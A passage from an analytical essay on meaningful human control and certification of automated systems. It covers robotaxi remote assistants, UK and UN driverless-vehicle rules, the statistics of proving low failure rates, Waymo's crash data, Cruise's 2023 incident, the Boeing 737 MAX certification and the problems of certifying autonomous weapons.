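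In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later worked out the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. They compare it with a model from traffic psychology that divides driving into planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls. A robotaxi passenger still does part of the planning but gives up choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls.

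### Remote assistants

Driverless taxis have no safety driver like Vasquez, but people still help them remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it sends a question to an assistant and can use or reject the answer. Waymo says that its assistants do not steer or drive the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, a US team that handles crashes and other incidents and can move a stopped car.

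Other companies set different limits on remote driving. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not allow any, and its lorries are supposed to pull over safely if an assistant fails to answer (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Tesla's assistants can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which is based on letters from seven companies.

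Delay limits what remote staff can do. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and May Mobility gave 500 milliseconds as its worst case. Even with no delay, an assistant who is not watching cannot prevent a sudden collision. In Santa Monica, the assistant became involved after a Waymo car had hit a student, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that the assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

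Assistants have more influence when a car has stopped and is waiting for an answer. In December 2025 Waymo agreed to recall its software because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on. It said a November update had already made them better than human drivers in such situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). On 12 January 2026 one of its cars stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked an assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

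A human was in the loop for that one question and made the mistake. In the weeks after the incident, all seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help because it cannot resolve something itself, so that is when it is least able to detect a wrong answer.

Markey's office also wondered whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence was to blame, but neither seems likely. A delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference when both the car and the bus are standing still. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. A simpler explanation is that people can easily misjudge a scene when they view it through a car's cameras to answer a narrow question.

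If such a mistake killed a child, the assistant could become the next moral crumple zone. But Waymo insists that its assistants only advise and that its software keeps all control, so it would have little ground for blaming them.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars need remote help. In March 2026 he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The SAE levels do not measure this, because a car that needs an answer once a month and one that needs an answer every few miles can both be Level 4.

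## Driverless taxis, the Boeing 737 MAX and the test of certification

A remote assistant cannot stop a driverless taxi from hitting someone who runs into the road. Pedestrians depend on what the company and its regulators learned about the car before they let it drive alone. Driverless taxis therefore rely on certification in place of real-time control, much as Cummings proposes for weapons, and civil transport has far more experience with this approach than any army. She wrote in Technology and Society that nobody had worked out how to certify that autonomous weapons, driverless cars or surgical robots outperform people. Since then, driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and dozens of governments have agreed on rules for approving them.

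### Who approves a driverless car

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They declare that a car meets the federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and can then sell it without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and forcing recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance about driverless cars, but the guidance will be voluntary and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

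In Britain, the government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it can be used. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires such vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 the government published a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), with draft principles for applying this standard. The government argues that the standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It also concedes that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of a careful and competent driver.

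The government therefore wants to judge cars by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and interact with other road users. British officials have adapted the scheme examiners use to assess learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach. It would compare a car with a driver good enough to be admitted to examiner training at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test body.

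A driving test can find common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. An examiner can assume that a person who handles ordinary traffic well will also recognise a lorry lying on its side, but cannot assume this of software, as Cummings's example of the overturned school bus showed. The British law partly allows for this by requiring the government to assess the self-driving fleet's actual performance every year.

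The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS, and the government expects the full system to be in place by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026). A temporary permit route for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Uber and the British company Wayve instead licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

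On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. The rules have two versions with the same requirements (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where officials approve each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether to put it into their own law. UN officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News).

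The rules set few fixed pass marks and rely on the manufacturer to write a "safety case", a documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to support this argument with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Auditors check how the company manages safety. After approval, the company has to report serious events and submit safety data every year, and the software may not change its own driving by learning on the road.

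The car must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide what that means. Under the proposed guidance, they would explain how they apply the standard, and no method would count as better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). One company could compare its cars with crash statistics and another with a model of an ideal driver.

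Experts were already discussing amendments in October. Britain pointed out that some requirements had no matching method of assessment. Japan warned that when a single AI model runs a car, from perception to decision, the car is hard to inspect and the cause of an accident is hard to find.

These rules come closer to what Cummings wants than the Pentagon's directive does, because they are international and compare the machine with a person. But the manufacturer still produces most of the evidence and helps choose the person the machine is compared with.

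### How many trials it takes to prove a low failure rate

If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less.

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the number of trials is about 3/p.

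*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

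By the same calculation, testers would need about 300 attacks without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than 1 per cent of the time.

Both figures are minimums. A single death would raise the requirement for cars to about 435 million miles, and a single wrong target would raise the requirement for the weapon to about 470 attacks. A machine that meets the standard can also fail the test. A weapon that chose the wrong target once in 200 attacks would have half the error rate that the 1 per cent standard allows, yet it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake.

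Small improvements over people are much harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars caused 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, the cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it at the same level of confidence, which would take their 100 cars around 500 years. By the same formula, showing that a weapon errs in 0.8 per cent of attacks when people err in 1 per cent would take over 12,000 trials.

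A difference takes fewer miles to detect when it is large or the events are common. Because injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent reduction in reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence comes in. In practice, the public has taken part in the trial, because much of the evidence has come from cars already carrying passengers.

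### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below come from a standard calculation on Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

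| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The company made the comparison itself, but the crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, other researchers can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

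The human baseline is the main source of uncertainty. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so the comparison depends heavily on the city. It adjusts each city's rate to reflect the areas where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32 per cent, that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

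An average driver is also a lower standard than a careful and competent one. Waymo has tested its software against a model of a sober driver who is watching the road, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re added a stricter baseline, drivers of recent car models. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than these drivers and 92 per cent fewer than drivers overall. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference, though the study does not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

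The results apply only to the places and roads where Waymo collected them. They leave out motorways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. They also combine every version of the software Waymo has used. Waymo correctly argues that splitting the data by version would make the results less certain, but a regulator deciding on a new version has to assume that it will perform like the old ones.

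The figures do not yet show anything about deaths alone. Waymo's mileage is just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the RAND figure applies only if nobody dies, and it is based on the death rate for all American roads. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

Waymo's cars did least well in rear-end crashes. They had 88 such crashes involving injuries, only 48 per cent fewer than expected. These made up about half of all their injury crashes. The figures do not show who was at fault. Many of the drivers behind may have been inattentive, but a car that brakes for no good reason would cause the same type of crash.

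### Cummings's crash research and the Cruise accident

Unexpected braking is one of the faults that Cummings studied. She advised NHTSA on vehicle safety in 2021 and 2022, and described what she had learned from driverless car crashes in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that human error remains under automation, though some of it has moved from drivers to the people who write the software. She also argued that AI failures are hard to predict, and that a car estimating probabilities does not exercise judgement under uncertainty.

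A crash in San Francisco in March 2023 illustrates her point. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The car made a mistake that a human driver would be very unlikely to make. According to Cruise's recall notice, it had predicted the bus's movement from the front section and did not react in time when the rear section, directly ahead, slowed down.

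In an early study of California crash reports, Cummings also found that Waymo's and Cruise's cars had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's much larger data set now shows that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Minor crashes are especially hard to compare, because driverless car companies must report even light contact, while people leave about 60 per cent of property-damage-only crashes unreported. Cummings's general claim that self-driving cars had not proved themselves is therefore much weaker now, at least for Waymo in its current cities. Her findings on strange failures have held up better, because a fleet with few crashes can still have some that no competent person would cause.

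The most serious example involved Cruise again. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

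Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and an engineering company examined the car's data for the firm. The engineers concluded that an alert human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Statistics like Waymo's would count this as one injury crash, which a human driver had started, but would not show that the car had lost track of a person underneath it.

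Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. According to Quinn Emanuel, they played the video to regulators but did not mention the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and later admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

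Regulators acted within weeks of getting the full video, faster than the US military did after the Belgrade bombing. But they had the authority to demand the recording and to take Cruise's cars off the road. Regulators need both powers when certification relies on the operator's reports, because the operator has the most to lose by reporting honestly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners go through a much stricter process than cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type before airlines can fly it. A failure that could destroy the aircraft has to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, proving this in flight would take three billion hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore rely largely on analysis of how each part could fail, how often that would happen and how the crew would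 respond.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

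On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moves it by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

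The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the fullest account of the certification in September 2020. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and correct it within about four seconds, so it did not treat such an activation as potentially catastrophic. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crews it relied on did not know the system existed.

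The certificate therefore depended on the kind of real-time human control that Cummings calls illusory. Boeing had automated a task and left the pilots to deal with the automation's failures, as the Army had done with Patriot. The MAX is a warning about relying on human supervisors as much as on certificates.

The FAA did not have the staff to check everything itself. American law lets it delegate reviews to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf while being paid by the manufacturer. The FAA delegated most of the work on the MAX, including the safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and many of the responsible FAA officials did not know. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA had failed to pass on concerns.

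Delegation has an advantage, since a manufacturer's engineers usually understand its aircraft better than any outsider. But they work for a company that wants its certificate soon. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to make MCAS look unimportant.

The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, because it expected that pilots who had been warned would cope. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

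Certification also didn't make it clear who was to blame. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. No senior executive faced charges. Prosecutors put one of the two pilots on trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

These failures do not justify abandoning certification. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, in aircraft that rely heavily on certified automation. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 after stricter certification. The new software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time they trigger it, and can no longer overpower the pilots, who now train for its failure in a simulator. Certification seems to work well when the reviewers are independent and investigators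 can trace each accident to its cause. The MAX shows the danger of letting a manufacturer effectively review its own assumptions.

### Differences between certifying vehicles and certifying weapons

The 3/p rule assumes that future use will resemble the trials. This is roughly true of traffic, because pedestrians in Phoenix behave much the same from month to month and hardly any of them try to cause a crash. In war, the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. If a weapon identified tanks correctly in all 300 trials, the rule would put its error rate below 1 per cent. That estimate would no longer hold once the enemy began parking its tanks among farm vehicles and covering them with agricultural sheeting.

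Testers can include an opposing team that tries to fool the weapon, as the Pentagon's directive already requires in some form. This helps, but the result depends on how inventive the team is. Even after 300 attempts by friendly engineers, testers cannot calculate a confidence level for how the weapon will handle the tricks a real enemy devises.

Weapons also provide much less evidence than cars. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and every mile tests the system. Firing 300 Tomahawks in tests would cost $300 million, at $1 million each. Testers can reduce the cost by flying only the sensor and software past the targets, but they then learn less about the final seconds of an attack. Cheap drones are an exception, since Ukraine uses enough of them to collect thousands of results. But a drone usually destroys itself along with its target, and there is no police report as there would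 be after a car crash, so the army that launched it may never learn who was in a vehicle it hit.

Whatever evidence exists about autonomous weapons usually stays secret. Outsiders can check Waymo's comparison because the law makes the company report its crashes to a separate regulator. A defence ministry often judges its own weapons, whereas the FAA remained separate from Boeing even after delegating most of its work. Because public data would help the enemy, independent inspectors with security clearance could do some of the checking, if they had the power to stop a weapon from entering service.

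No one has established a human error rate for attacks that could serve as a benchmark, as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles does for driving. The available figures differ widely. Officials misidentified one of the more than 900 targets they prepared for the 1999 air campaign, or about 0.1 per cent, while two of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. A new weapon would need about 2,700 trials without a mistake to show that it was better than the first figure, but only 15 to show that it was better than the second. Neither rate is a general standard, because the tasks were different. Testers would need a separate human rate for each kind of attack and setting, and armed forces have rarely recorded their mistakes carefully enough to supply one.

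The hardest difference to remove is that a weapon is supposed to do harm. Every road injury is a bad result, so a regulator can count injuries and prefer the car that causes fewer. With weapons, someone first has to decide whether each death was lawful. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a truck driver delivering food to soldiers was a legitimate target, or whether the expected harm to a neighbouring family was excessive. A test score would depend on these judgments, so different legal teams could score the same attacks differently.

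Certification would be easier for some weapons, such as a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles. Its task is clear, and testers can repeat it many times and agree on what counts as a failure. Certification would be hardest for a weapon that searches for soldiers in a town, because each trial would need a legal judgement and the enemy would have a strong reason to imitate civilians.

A pedestrian in San Francisco benefits if driverless cars reduce crashes, and can sue the company or vote for stricter rules. But a civilian in an enemy town has no say in whether a weapon is certified, and usually no way to challenge the certification after an attack.
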